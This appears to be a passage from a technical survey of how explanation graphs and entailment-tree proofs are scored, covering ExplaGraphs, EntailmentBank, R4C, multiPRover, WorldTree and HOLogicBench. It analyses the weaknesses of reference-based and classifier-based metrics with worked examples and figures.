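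Part of that distance comes from errors in predicting the stance, not from the graphs. A model still predicts the stance, and it was right for 91% of items when it had the human graph to read. The other 9% automatically get a distance of 1, which adds 0.09 to the average. The remaining 0.29 comes from the 91% of items with the correct stance, whose average distance is about 0.32. The same adjustment raises G-BERTScore from 71 to about 78 and semantic correctness from 83.5 to about 92.

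A system that always predicted the right stance and wrote graphs as good as the annotators' would therefore probably get a distance of around 0.32, not 0. Much of that distance comes from legitimate choices about wording, detail and which facts to mention, although some must come from faulty references. Edge importance has a similar problem, since only about half the edges in human graphs count as important even after the adjustment for stance.

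The human figures are not an upper limit either, because a system that learned the annotators' most common phrasings could match each annotator more closely than the annotators match one another, without explaining anything better.

### One model grading another

The classifier avoids the problem of multiple valid graphs, but it makes errors of its own. On the structurally correct graphs that systems produced, its label matched the human label 68% of the time. Across the five systems in the 2021 study, people accepted only about 26% of the graphs that reached them, so a grader that rejected every graph would have been right about 74% of the time. The 68% and 74% figures are not strictly comparable, since the 68% appears to cover all three labels, but 68% agreement is still weak evidence that the classifier can judge an individual graph.

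It did better at ranking systems, and put all five in the same order as the human judges. But it accepted too many graphs, particularly machine-written ones. It accepted 20% of the best system's graphs, while people accepted 12.5%, and it accepted nearly twice as many of the weakest system's graphs as people did. For human-written graphs, the gap was only about three percentage points.

Such errors could be worse when the classifier scores the best 2021 system, because both build on RoBERTa and may make some of the same mistakes. Developers who tune a system to raise the classifier's score may also end up training it to produce graphs that score well without being better explanations. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their metric is "not meant to replace human evaluation", and they also had people judge every structurally correct graph. That is a reasonable safeguard for their own study,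 but it protects later users only if they have people judge the graphs too.

### Training on correct and incorrect graphs

Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2022), in *Explanation Graph Generation via Pre-trained Language Models*, tried to improve the graphs through contrastive learning, which trains a model to distinguish good examples from bad ones. They made good examples by replacing added concepts with synonyms. They made bad ones by disconnecting graphs, creating cycles and swapping relations, and also used graphs that human verifiers had rejected while the dataset was being built.

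A larger T5 model had already raised semantic correctness from 19.0 to 34.7. Training with the bad examples raised it further, to 43.5. A version that also used the good examples scored slightly lower, at 42.5, but produced more structurally correct graphs.

On the development set, adding the rejected human graphs to the other bad examples increased semantic correctness from 35.1 to 38.4, while every other graph score got slightly worse. The generated graphs may have made more sense, or the system may have learned to produce graphs that the classifier scores highly, since the classifier was trained on data from the same verification process. A human comparison gives some support to the first explanation. On 150 items where both systems had the right stance and structure, judges preferred the newly trained system's graph 43% of the time and the ordinary T5 model's 30% of the time.

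In another experiment, Saha, Yadav and Bansal used the classifier both to choose extra bad examples for training and to score the results. Semantic correctness barely changed, rising from 38.4 to 38.7, while choosing the examples by a simple rule raised it to 40.2. Using the same classifier for both tasks risked inflating the score, but there is no sign that it did so here.

The 2022 results also show that a graph can be similar to a reference without being correct. The version trained on both good and bad examples had an average edit distance of 0.52 on the test set, but this includes the 39.5% of items that failed on stance or structure and so had a distance of 1. The rest averaged about 0.21, which is closer to the references than the 0.32 between two people's graphs. Yet the classifier rejected about 30% of these graphs, compared with 8% of the human ones, so the smaller distance doesn't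 show better reasoning. The comparison of distances also isn't quite fair to people, because the system's graph may have had two references to match and the items that passed may have been easier.

### Graphs built in a different way

Both trained metrics depend on the input graphs resembling their training data. This was a problem for Plenz, Opitz and colleagues (2023) in *Similarity-weighted Construction of Contextualized Commonsense Knowledge Graphs for Knowledge-intense Argumentation Tasks*. Their method extracts a graph from an existing collection of facts rather than generating one. It finds short paths between the argument and the belief that stay close to the topic. These graphs need not follow the ExplaGraphs structural rules, so Plenz and colleagues dropped the classifier, edge importance, and the checks on stance and structure. They kept G-BERTScore and edit distance, and added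 an F1 score for exact matches between edges.

The two ways of comparing edges favored different systems. The smallest version of the new method scored an exact-match F1 of 22.1, while none of the earlier trained systems exceeded 4.9. On G-BERTScore, the new method scored 66.9 and the best trained system 78.0. Plenz and colleagues use exact matching as their main measure and conclude that the trained systems find the right concepts but connect them badly.

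Exact matching gave their method a large advantage, though, because they built the collection of facts for this test from the dataset's own reference graphs, including those for the test items. Their method could retrieve an annotator's exact words, while the trained systems had to generate the wording. G-BERTScore gives credit for paraphrases, so it is probably fairer here, although it penalizes errors in small but important words too lightly.

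Plenz and colleagues also had two people judge graphs drawn from ConceptNet for 115 supporting arguments. Both judges considered the graph a complete explanation in about 30% of cases, and at least one did in 59%. They therefore disagreed about completeness in about 29% of cases, and a single yes-or-no label from a classifier doesn't show that much uncertainty.

### Combining several graphs

*MIDGARD* takes advantage of the variety among possible graphs. Nair and Wang (2024), who introduced *MIDGARD*, ask a language model for ten graphs of the same item and merge them, on the assumption that edges which recur are more likely to be right. For a candidate merged graph, they measure the cost of turning it into one of the samples:

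cost = λa + (1 − λ)d

Here *a* is the number of edges to add, *d* is the number to delete, and λ sets their relative weight. If an edge appears in a share *p* of the samples, the average penalty is λp for leaving it out and (1 − λ)(1 − p) for including it. Including it has the lower penalty when *p* is greater than 1 − λ. The program keeps the set of edges with the lowest average penalty that doesn't contain a cycle.

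With λ at 0.5, an edge has to appear in more than half the samples to be included in the merged graph. Code Llama's ten samples per item never produced such an edge, even though the program treats nodes with similar wording as the same, so every merged graph was empty. Nair and Wang got much better results by using a few examples to choose λ, which let them keep rarer edges.

| Model and method | Structural correctness | Semantic correctness | G-BERTScore | Edit distance |
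|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one graph | 23.7 | 7.6 | 18.6 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5, merged | 30.3 | 17.7 | 22.4 | 0.82 |
| Code Llama, one graph | 36.6 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 0.76 |
| Code Llama, merged | 39.4 | 20.2 | 29.7 | 0.76 |

Merging more than doubled GPT-3.5's semantic correctness but hardly affected its edit distance. Code Llama's edit distance rose slightly, from 0.756 to 0.764. Either the merged graphs explain the stance better in ways that the references don't capture, or the classifier accepts too many of them. Telling which is true would require human judgments of the same graphs. Readers also can't rank these systems against those of 2021 and 2022, because Nair and Wang supplied the correct stance and used the development set. Both models date from 2023, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models.

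### When only the stance counts

Some researchers use ExplaGraphs without scoring the graphs. In *Text-To-KG Alignment*, Wold, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023) compared ways of retrieving background knowledge by adding a graph to the input of a stance classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 69.7% with no graph and 80.3% with the human-written one. Graphs retrieved by matching words made no clear difference to accuracy.

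This is a sensible test of whether a graph contains information that helps predict the stance, but a helpful graph may still be a poor explanation. Wold and colleagues removed the direction of the edges before giving the graphs to the classifier, so "factory farming causes food" and "food causes factory farming" would have had the same effect. The annotators also knew the correct stance when they drew their graphs, so some of the gain may come from hints about the answer.

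## EntailmentBank and the single reference tree

An *entailment tree* is a proof written in ordinary sentences. Its leaves are known facts, each step combines facts or earlier conclusions into a new conclusion, and the root is the statement to be proved. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a dataset of 1,840 such trees for school science questions. EntailmentBank's evaluation compares each explanation with a single reference tree for the question, whereas ExplaGraphs uses several kinds of score. A valid explanation in another form can therefore lose all credit for its reasoning.

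One question asks which phase of the moon follows a waxing gibbous. The tree for "full moon" starts from three facts:

1. A full moon is a kind of phase of the moon.
2. A waxing gibbous is a kind of phase of the moon.
3. A full moon occurs after a waxing gibbous moon.

Together they prove that a full moon is the phase that occurs after a waxing gibbous.

Three trained students wrote the trees in EntailmentBank. They picked facts from a shortlist, added any that were missing, and wrote the intermediate conclusions. Another author then reviewed each step. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole dataset took about 600 hours. The average tree has 7.6 sentences and 3.2 steps. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the longest has 17. The conclusion of each step has to be something a person would typically infer from the premises, which is a looser standard than in formal logic.

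### Correctness apart from usefulness

Dalvi and colleagues judge whether a derivation is correct and leave aside which parts of it a reader would want to see. For example, the derivation for a question about the moon includes the fact that a full moon is one of its phases, which an adult wouldn't need to hear. Separating the two is sensible because correctness is easier to judge objectively than helpfulness. But the separation is incomplete, because the guidelines told annotators to include everything a young child would need to know, and that choice of reader affects which facts a tree should contain.

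The dataset sets three tasks:

- In Task 1, the system receives exactly the facts in the reference tree and has to arrange them.
- In Task 2, it also receives 15 to 20 irrelevant sentences.
- In Task 3, it has to find the facts in a collection of roughly 12,000 sentences.

In every task the system also receives the correct answer and the statement to prove. The trees therefore explain a known answer, and even a perfect tree would not show how a system could have reached the answer by itself.

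### From leaf facts to four scores

Scoring starts by aligning the conclusions in the two trees. For each conclusion, a program collects all the leaf facts beneath it. It then compares these sets by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one conclusion rests on facts 1 and 2 and another on facts 1, 2 and 3, they share two of three facts, so their similarity is 2/3. The program pairs each of the system's conclusions with the most similar reference conclusion, taking the first if several tie. A conclusion that shares no facts with any reference conclusion is paired with a blank. The program ignores wording when it pairs conclusions. The method is adapted from one for R4C, a dataset that accepts more than one derivation.

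Four scores follow:

- *Leaves* is the F1 score for the facts that the tree uses.
- *Steps* is the F1 score for steps. A step counts as correct only if its premises are exactly those of the paired reference step.
- *Intermediates* is the F1 score for the text of the conclusions. A conclusion counts as correct if BLEURT, a trained model of sentence similarity, gives it and its partner more than 0.28.
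- *Overall* is 1 if the other three scores are all perfect, and 0 otherwise.

Dalvi and colleagues define a tree as valid if each conclusion follows from the sentences directly beneath it. None of the four scores tests whether a tree is valid. The comparison of wording is also approximate. On 300 hand-scored pairs, BLEURT's specificity was 0.80, so about one in five mismatched pairs passed as a match.

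The table gives the results for EntailmentWriter, a language model with 11 billion parameters that Dalvi and colleagues trained to write whole trees.

| Task | Leaves | Steps | Intermediates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reference facts only | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
| 2: with irrelevant sentences | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| 3: whole collection | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9 |

### A valid tree with no correct steps

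Dalvi and colleagues give an example of how the scoring can fail. The reference tree combines facts s1, s2 and s3 in a single step to reach the final statement. The system's tree first combines s1 and s2 into an intermediate conclusion, then adds s3. The system's tree is valid, but it scores 100% on leaves and 0% on steps.

The moon question has this shape. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *METGEN*, show that the reference uses all three facts at once, while their own system first concludes that a full moon and a waxing gibbous are both phases of the moon. The reference has only one conclusion, so both of the system's conclusions are paired with it:

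| System's conclusion | Leaf facts beneath it | Jaccard similarity | Premises in the system's tree | Premises in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are phases of the moon | 1, 2 | 2/3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| A full moon follows a waxing gibbous | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | first conclusion, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

In both rows, the premises on the two sides differ, so both steps count as wrong. The alignment worked as designed, and a better one would not help because the reference has no matching step. The system's steps arguably fit the annotators' guidelines better than the reference's do. Under those guidelines, each step should be a single inference, such as joining two facts.

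To estimate how often this happens, Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 randomly chosen trees from Task 1 and found 58% fully correct, compared with about 35% by the automatic score. They also examined 50 trees from the development set that the automatic score had marked as imperfect. Most of these low scores were correct, and about half of the trees had wrong or missing facts. About a quarter of the trees were valid, most often because the same facts can be arranged in several ways.

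The gap of 23 points is a rough estimate. With only 50 trees, the 58% could easily be off by ten points, and the automatic figure covers all 340 test questions, not just those 50 trees. The paper gives the automatic figure as 35.3% in its results table and 35.6% in the discussion. The 35.6% probably predates a May 2022 fix to the official scoring program, which Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) report in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*. Hong and colleagues quote 35.6% from the version of the paper published before the fix.

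The bug had a larger effect on the scores for intermediate conclusions. According to Hong and colleagues, the program could mark all of a tree's intermediate conclusions as correct even if some from the reference were missing. In Task 1, the published share of trees with perfect intermediates fell from 52.9% to 38.5% after the correction.

Having a single reference probably lowers the scores of longer proofs most. Three facts can be grouped into a tree in 4 ways, four facts in 26 and five in 236. Many of these trees would make awkward explanations, but all can be valid if an intermediate conclusion may simply join its premises with "and". In Task 2, EntailmentWriter's overall score was 79.3% for questions whose reference has one step, 17.9% for two steps and zero for three. Longer proofs are also harder to write, so the drop could come from the system's errors, the metric's or both. Yang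 and colleagues therefore used the leaves score to study the effect of length, since different valid trees often use the same facts.

### Treating the reference as the only valid tree

Dalvi and colleagues knew that a question could have several valid trees, and tried to keep systems from building the others. They treated the reference tree as the only valid one, except that its premises or steps could be reordered. In Tasks 1 and 2, they expected the short list of sentences to rule out most alternatives. For each question in Task 3, they removed sentences from the collection that were similar to the reference facts. They described these measures as reasonable but "not fool-proof".

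In return, anyone can run the test cheaply and repeat it exactly. Without the removals in Task 3, a system would lose credit for finding an equivalent fact with slightly different wording.

But even with some facts removed, a system can arrange the remaining ones differently. Task 1 supplies only the reference facts, so alternative trees should be least likely there, yet people accepted 58% of the trees in that task and only about 35% passed the metric. Removing similar sentences also doesn't prevent a system from reaching the conclusion through unrelated facts. In the library example, it might remove the premises about public holidays, which resemble those about Sundays, but it would leave the premises about a burst pipe and a flooded reading room.

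The removals also make Task 3 less realistic. Someone searching a real collection would accept any sound proof, but Task 3 tests whether a system can find one particular proof after most of its close alternatives have been removed. Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, raised the overall score on this task from 2.9% to 11.5% by searching for new facts before each step. That is clear progress at recovering the annotators' trees, but the score doesn't measure how many other valid trees either system produced.

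### Full marks for an invalid conclusion

The scoring can also be too generous. Hong and colleagues give an example in which the system draws a conclusion from one relevant fact and one irrelevant one. The conclusion doesn't follow, and the tree scores 0 for steps, but it still scores 1.0 for intermediates.

Two features of the scoring program cause this. First, the program can pair several of the system's conclusions with the same reference conclusion without penalty. In the example, it pairs both the invalid conclusion and the final statement with the reference's final statement, and the invalid one is similar enough in wording to pass. Second, the program counts the final statement as an intermediate conclusion even though the system received it in the question. Half of the reference trees have only one or two steps, so the final statement makes up at least half of the intermediate conclusions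 in those trees.

The effect is probably visible in EntailmentWriter's Task 3 results, where it scores 35.9 for intermediates but only 7.4 for steps. The invalid tree in the example would still get an overall score of 0, because its leaves and steps are wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the all-or-nothing scores, which are stricter but still penalize valid trees whose structure differs from the reference.

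They also had three students judge trees for 100 test questions. METGEN builds a tree one step at a time, using modules trained for particular kinds of inference. The table compares it with two versions of EntailmentWriter of roughly similar size and gives the percentage of trees that were valid under the metric and the percentage that the students judged valid.

| System | Task 1, metric | Task 1, people | Task 2, metric | Task 2, people |
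|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentWriter, whole tree at once | 35 | 46 | 21 | 26 |
| EntailmentWriter, part by part | 35 | 47 | 25 | 35 |
| METGEN | 36 | 53 | 27 | 39 |

The metric underestimates every system, some more than others. In Task 1, METGEN leads by one point according to the metric and by six or seven according to people. The metric puts METGEN at a disadvantage because all of METGEN's steps have exactly two premises, while 26% of the reference trees in the test set include a step with more. METGEN gets an overall score of 0 on all of those trees, however good its reasoning. Adding a fixed correction to every score would therefore not make the comparison fair. The metric still ranks the systems in nearly the same order as the students do, so it is useful for detecting large differences.

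The contrast is greater for single steps. In Task 2, the students judged 38% of EntailmentWriter's steps and 70% of METGEN's to be valid, but the F1 scores for steps were 39.5 and 41.3. Yang and colleagues found something similar when they added a search for proofs whose steps a trained checker rates as valid. The share of valid steps in a sample of 100 rose from 65% to 77%, while the F1 score for steps rose only from 45.9 to 47.2. The F1 scores alone therefore miss most of the improvement in validity. Comparing steps with the reference is still useful, because a valid step may be irrelevant to the statement being proved.

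### Training a system to match the reference

*RLET* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses the alignment between trees as a training reward. A step receives 1 if its premises exactly match those of the paired reference step and −1 if they don't, so the two valid steps in the rearranged moon tree would each receive −1.

This training raised the F1 score for steps in Task 1 from 50.1 to 54.6. It probably made the system better at choosing which facts belong together, but some of the gain may come from learning the annotators' habits. Like METGEN, the system uses only two premises per step. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers its score, but call it a minor limitation because real reasoning has no strict format. They also withheld the answer, so the system had to reach it from the question and the facts. The overall score fell from 34.8% to 22.9% in Task 1 and from 25.7% to 11.8% in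 Task 2, which suggests knowing the answer makes a tree much easier to write.

Researchers continued to compare system outputs with the reference tree after these criticisms. For example, *SEER* (2024), which also trains a system by reinforcement learning, follows the 2021 method on EntailmentBank.

### Checking each step instead

The main alternative is to test step validity directly, without using a reference. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, compute three quantities for each step *i*:

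correctness within the step = P(the premises entail the conclusion)

consistency = 1 − max P(an earlier statement contradicts the conclusion)

information gain = log P(answer | steps 1 to *i*) − log P(answer | steps 1 to *i* − 1)

Language models estimate the probabilities. The third measure is meant to catch repeated or irrelevant steps, which can be valid without making the answer easier to predict. On each measure, a chain of steps gets the score of its worst step. The rearranged moon tree should do well on the first two, because the measures don't depend on how an annotator grouped the facts.

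Prasad and colleagues tested these measures by planting errors in EntailmentBank's proofs. On their scale, 1 means every flawed chain scores below every sound one, and 0 means the measure is no better than chance. The correctness measures scored 0.89 for invented content and 0.88 for negated conclusions, while the best earlier metrics scored 0.62 and 0.82. The correctness measures scored only 0.39 for swaps, the third kind of error. Information gain scored between 0.66 and 0.68 for repeated, paraphrased and irrelevant steps. But about 27% of the human-written proofs contained at least one step with no information gain, so low information gain is weak evidence of a fault.

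Planted errors are also easier to find than natural ones. On language models' solutions to arithmetic word problems, the best of the new measures reached only 0.36 for overall quality as judged by people. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) reports worse results for two of them on an artificial set of reasoning chains, so a measure that works on one kind of text may be useless on another. The measure of correctness within the step had an F1 score of 0.18 and the measure of consistency had 0.45, compared with 0.88 for a language model acting as judge and about 0.93 for the paper's own method, ARES. The first measure's recall was exactly 0.5 with no variation, which suggests that it classified every step the same way.

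Checking steps also requires a standard for what counts as valid. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped create EntailmentBank, criticize work on entailment trees for testing how well systems reconstruct a reference while avoiding the question of validity. They rate each step from 1 to 5 on whether its premises are true, relevant, not redundant and sufficient. One step concludes that erosion made the Grand Canyon wide because erosion can change landscapes, the canyon is a landscape, and becoming wider is one of the ways it changed. The premises are true but don't establish that erosion caused the widening, so the step gets 2 for sufficiency.

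With these detailed instructions, pairs of annotators agreed on 79% of steps, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier datasets where annotators judged only whether the reasoning went wrong. Only 27% of about 1,000 steps proposed by GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored 4 or 5 for sufficiency.

Weir and colleagues then had GPT-4 apply the same instructions to whole trees. Their *tree integrity* score is the score of the weakest step, on the reasoning that one bad step can ruin a proof. On EntailmentBank's test questions, it ranked two simple tree generators differently from their accuracy at choosing answers:

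| System | Answers correct | Tree integrity |
|---|---|---|
| TreeWise, a system that searches for proofs | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| Generator that writes one step at a time | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| Generator that writes the whole tree at once | 68.7 | 66.4 |

All three systems in the table use smaller models trained on GPT-4's judgments of steps. GPT-4 also assigns the integrity scores, so the systems' scores may be inflated. Replacing these models in TreeWise with ones not trained on GPT-4's judgments lowered integrity to 71.6 and accuracy to 72.8%. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the training helped, because accuracy doesn't depend on GPT-4's ratings of the trees. Those ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.61 on science questions and 0.44 on questions about Wikipedia articles, so GPT-4's rating of a single step is not very reliable.

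If a tree is scored by its weakest step, one wrongly rejected step is enough to reject the whole tree. If a checker wrongly rejected 5% of valid steps, and its errors were independent, it would reject about 14% of valid three-step trees and 40% of valid ten-step trees. Long proofs would again look worse than they are, though for a different reason than in EntailmentBank.

Other checks also set requirements for the size of a step or the structure of the argument. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to check whether the premises entail the conclusion, then whether the inference is a single, indivisible step. The system's version of the moon proof could do better than the reference on the second criterion, because it splits a three-premise step into two.

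*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses the idea of entailment trees to find errors in answers based on supplied texts. Its checker uses a small model to test for entailment, joins the results into a graph, and looks for patterns that indicate a defect. Over 390 answers, it found 92.7% of the defects, compared with 91.5% for a language model acting as judge, and raised about a quarter fewer false alarms. The small model performed poorly alone, so the improvement came from the graph. But the checker failed on tasks that involve paraphrase, which could be a serious weakness for entailment trees, since their intermediate conclusions often reword the facts beneath them.

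## R4C, multiPRover and BIMR accept more than one derivation

A valid explanation can lose credit because it differs from the only reference, so some benchmarks accept more than one reference. R4C, a dataset of questions about short articles, gives each question three reference derivations written by different people. The data for multiPRover, a system that writes proofs, lists every proof of each answer. BIMR, a benchmark for reasoning over knowledge graphs, scores general rules, and any explanation that follows a rule gets that rule's score.

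### The best of three references

Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2020), in *R4C*, took their questions from HotpotQA, a collection designed so that answers depend on facts from more than one article. One question asks where the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The system has to give the answer and a *derivation*, a set of short steps that each link two entities by a relation:

- *Big Stone Gap* → has as its director → Adriana Trigiani
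- Trigiani → is based in → Greenwich Village

About 68% of the reference derivations have two steps, and only 9% have more than three.

Scoring starts with a similarity between 0 and 1, a(d, g), for each step *d* in the system's derivation D and each step *g* in a reference G. A program finds the one-to-one pairing of steps with the highest total:

c(D, G) = max over one-to-one pairings of Σ a(d, g)

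It does this for all three references and keeps the one with the highest total, G*. Then:

precision = c(D, G*) / steps in D

recall = c(D, G*) / steps in G*

In the paper's example, the system gives three steps and the reference has five. The best pairing has similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8, which add up to 1.9. Precision is therefore 1.9/3 ≈ 0.63, recall is 1.9/5 = 0.38, and F1 is about 0.48.

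The score has three versions. The entity score compares only the two entities in each step, the relation score compares only the relation, and the full score averages the similarities of all three parts. To compare two phrases, Inoue and colleagues count the single-character edits that turn one into the other and adjust for length. This is quick to compute but has little to do with meaning. If the adjustment divides by the length of the longer phrase, "is in" has a similarity of 0.38 to "is located in", which means the same, and 0.56 to "is not in", which means the opposite.

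The formula can also select the wrong reference, because a longer reference offers more chances to match. Suppose a two-step derivation has a total similarity of 1.8 to a two-step reference and 1.9 to a five-step one. The formula selects the five-step reference because its total similarity is higher, even though the derivation's F1 would be 0.54 against that reference and 0.90 against the two-step one. Selecting the reference with the highest F1 would avoid this.

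Keeping the references separate avoids the problem pooling would cause in the library puzzle. If the Sunday proof and the holiday proof were separate references, either proof would score 1, while the broken explanation that cites premises 1 and 4 would get an F1 of 0.5 because it matches only half of each.

### Do extra references make the score more accurate?

Inoue and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each reference derivation was enough to answer its question, and the majority said yes for 95.2%. Agreement between workers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.263, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts also found that 48 of 50 steps sampled from these derivations followed from their source sentences. Inoue and colleagues don't report how well their scores for a system's derivations agree with human judgments.

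The evidence for the metric comes from derivations that qualified workers wrote for 100 questions. The table shows the derivations' F1 scores against one, two and three references.

| References | Entity | Relation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.4 | 55.5 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 73.2 |
| 3 | 81.4 | 70.0 | 75.6 |

Relations gain the most, probably because people phrase them in more ways than they phrase names. Inoue and colleagues conclude that the references are diverse enough to capture what people write. But adding a reference can never lower the highest total similarity, so bad derivations would tend to gain too. The extra references make the score more accurate only if they widen the gap between good and bad derivations, and the study doesn't test this.

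A simple baseline suggests that the gap is fairly narrow. It turns each sentence that contains evidence into a step made up of the article's title, the main verb and the phrase after it. This scores 55.4, compared with 75.6 for people, even though the method does not select facts by their relevance to the question.

There is little evidence of how the metric ranks real systems. The leaderboard on the project's website, *About R4C*, lists only the human score and two simple baselines, all from May 2020.

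### Asking for every proof

The system in *PRover* (2020) answers true-or-false questions about a small set of facts and rules in English, such as "Robin is a bird" and "All birds can fly". It also produces a proof graph, whose nodes are the facts and rules it used. An additional node stands for *negation as failure*, the convention that a statement is false if nothing in the rule base proves it.

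Each fact and rule has its own label, so comparing proofs doesn't depend on wording. A question can have several reference proofs, and a proof is correct only if its nodes and edges exactly match one of them. On a test set with questions up to five levels deep, 87.1% of the proofs were correct. At depth five, only 65.1% were correct, even though the system found six of the seven edges on average.

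Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), in *MULTIPROVER*, asked for all the proofs instead. This is possible because the main datasets are synthetic and come with every proof of each answer. Up to 13% of the questions in a dataset have several proofs, and the share is 23% among the deepest questions. The scores for each question are:

precision = predicted proofs that match a reference / all predicted proofs

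recall = reference proofs that the system found / all reference proofs

The reported precision, recall and F1 are averages over questions. *Full accuracy* is the share of questions for which the answer and the whole set of proofs are exactly right.

Exact matching makes it obvious which predicted proof corresponds to which reference. During training it is less obvious, because the predictions are still probabilities and a set of proofs has no natural order. Training therefore uses optimal assignment to pair each predicted proof *i* with a reference π(i) so that the total error is as low as possible:

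error = min over pairings π of Σᵢ [node error(i, π(i)) + edge error(i, π(i))]

Without this, the system would be penalized for finding the right proofs in a different order.

Saha and colleagues tested two versions of multiPRover. One predicts all the proofs in parallel, while the other predicts them one at a time, taking the earlier ones into account, until it produces an empty proof. They also extended PRover by training it on each proof separately and having it output its three best proofs for every question.

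| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRover, one proof | 87.1 | 84.0 | 84.7 | 81.2 |
| PRover, always three proofs | 33.3 | 86.7 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| PRover, with a classifier choosing the number | 83.9 | 83.4 | 82.6 | 77.3 |
| multiPRover, in parallel | 87.2 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 83.8 |
| multiPRover, in sequence | 89.1 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 85.5 |

Saha and colleagues describe the extended PRover's precision, which they give as 34% in their introduction, as a drastic failure. They blame the lack of joint training and the fixed number of proofs. The fixed number accounts for most of the drop. About 87% of the questions have only one proof, and a system that always outputs three can't have a precision above a third on those. When a classifier first predicted how many proofs to output, precision returned to 83.9%.

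The sequential version of multiPRover improves F1 by four points over the original PRover. But it still finds fewer proofs than a perfect system that gave only one proof per question, which would have a recall of 92%. It did learn not to add unnecessary proofs. On a hand-written test set in which every question has a single proof, its F1 was 82.3, compared with 80.7 for PRover.

### One output scored both ways

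Scoring the original PRover's proofs under two rules shows how much the rule matters. PRover is right on 87.1% of questions if it has to match only one of the reference proofs, and on 81.2% if it has to find all of them. The difference is the 5.9% of questions where PRover gave a correct proof but missed at least one other.

PRover did worse on questions with several acceptable proofs. If 13% of the questions have several proofs, these figures imply that PRover found a correct one for only about 45% of them, compared with about 93% of the questions with a single proof. This is probably because questions with several proofs tend to need deeper reasoning.

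In the library puzzle, a system that gives only the Sunday proof would score 1 under the best-match rule. Under the coverage rule, it would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, and it would fail on full accuracy. One proof is enough to explain why the library is closed, but someone who wants to know what would have to change for it to open needs both, since the holiday would keep it closed even if today were Monday.

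The coverage rule also depends more than the best-match rule on a complete list of reference proofs. If the list omits a valid proof, the best-match rule is unfair only to a system that chooses that proof. The coverage rule lowers the precision of any system that includes the omitted proof, even one that also found every proof on the list. Coverage therefore suits closed rule bases, where a program can list all the proofs, better than open collections of facts.

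### References are rarely complete

*On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (Jansen, Smith and colleagues, 2021) measured how much a single reference explanation can leave out. It used WorldTree V2, which explains the answers to school science questions with an average of six facts. One question asks what is likely to happen when people clear trees from land, and the answer is soil erosion. The reference explanation is that plant roots inhibit erosion and that removing an inhibitor causes a process to happen. A system's explanation was that tree roots decrease erosion and that deforestation therefore increases it. The two explanations share no facts, so the system scored zero.

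Science teachers rated a shortlist of about 29 facts for each question. They found an average of about 18 relevant facts per question that were missing from the references, or 80,600 across all questions, and judged more than half of these important. The true number is probably higher, because the collection has about 9,000 facts and nobody rated the ones outside the shortlists.

Adding the facts that the teachers considered important moved one model from last to first on a measure of how well systems rank relevant facts. Its score rose from 0.49 to 0.63, while the previous leader's rose only from 0.57 to 0.61. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the new leader had trained on the teachers' ratings.

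A list of relevant facts doesn't show whether an explanation is complete, so Jansen and colleagues also judged whole explanations for 50 questions. The table gives the percentage of explanations rated complete by comparison with the reference and by people.

| System | By reference | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Text generator | 10 | 44 |
| Fact ranker | 36 | 72 |
| Template-based system | 21 | 44 |

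Judged against the reference, the template-based system looks twice as good as the text generator, but one of the paper's authors rated them equally. A teacher agreed with 89% of that author's judgments.

Jansen and colleagues doubt that collecting more references would solve the problem for long explanations. Crowdworkers for another dataset, eQASC, rated ten possible chains for each question and found 2.6 valid ones on average, even though each chain had only two facts. Collecting references is also expensive. Each R4C derivation cost 30 cents, so three for each of the 6,000 sampled questions would have cost $5,400 before any quality checks, and most of those derivations have only two steps.

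Best-match scoring is also more lenient on questions with more references. If a wrong explanation has an independent 10% chance of passing as a match for each reference, it would pass 27% of the time with three references and 65% of the time with ten. R4C avoids this by keeping only questions with exactly three derivations.

### HOLogicBench and the choice of references

*HOLogicBench* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has the opposite problem of having too many reference derivations. Its 1,379 cases concern law and expense claims, and the system often has to reason about the rules themselves, for example to decide which of two travel policies overrides the other. The rules have formal versions, so a program can list every derivation without redundant parts, an average of 192 per case.

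The benchmark's main metrics compare a model's explanation with every reference and keep the highest similarity. One of them, BERTScore, barely distinguished five models on a sample of 500 cases, with scores between 75.5 and 76.1.

Wu and colleagues therefore scored the same sample in more detail. For each explanation, a program retrieved up to three references with the most similar steps. A language model, GPT-6-Luna, then matched the explanation's steps to those in each reference. Precision is the share of the explanation's steps that match, and coverage is the share of the reference's steps that the explanation gets right. The reported scores come from the reference with the highest F1.

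These F1 scores ranged from 22.6 to 27.8, even though the models answered between 55% and 69% of the cases correctly. MiniMax-M3 and Gemini-3.1-Flash had similar accuracy, at 69% and 67%, but their coverage was 31.5% and 19.9%, respectively.

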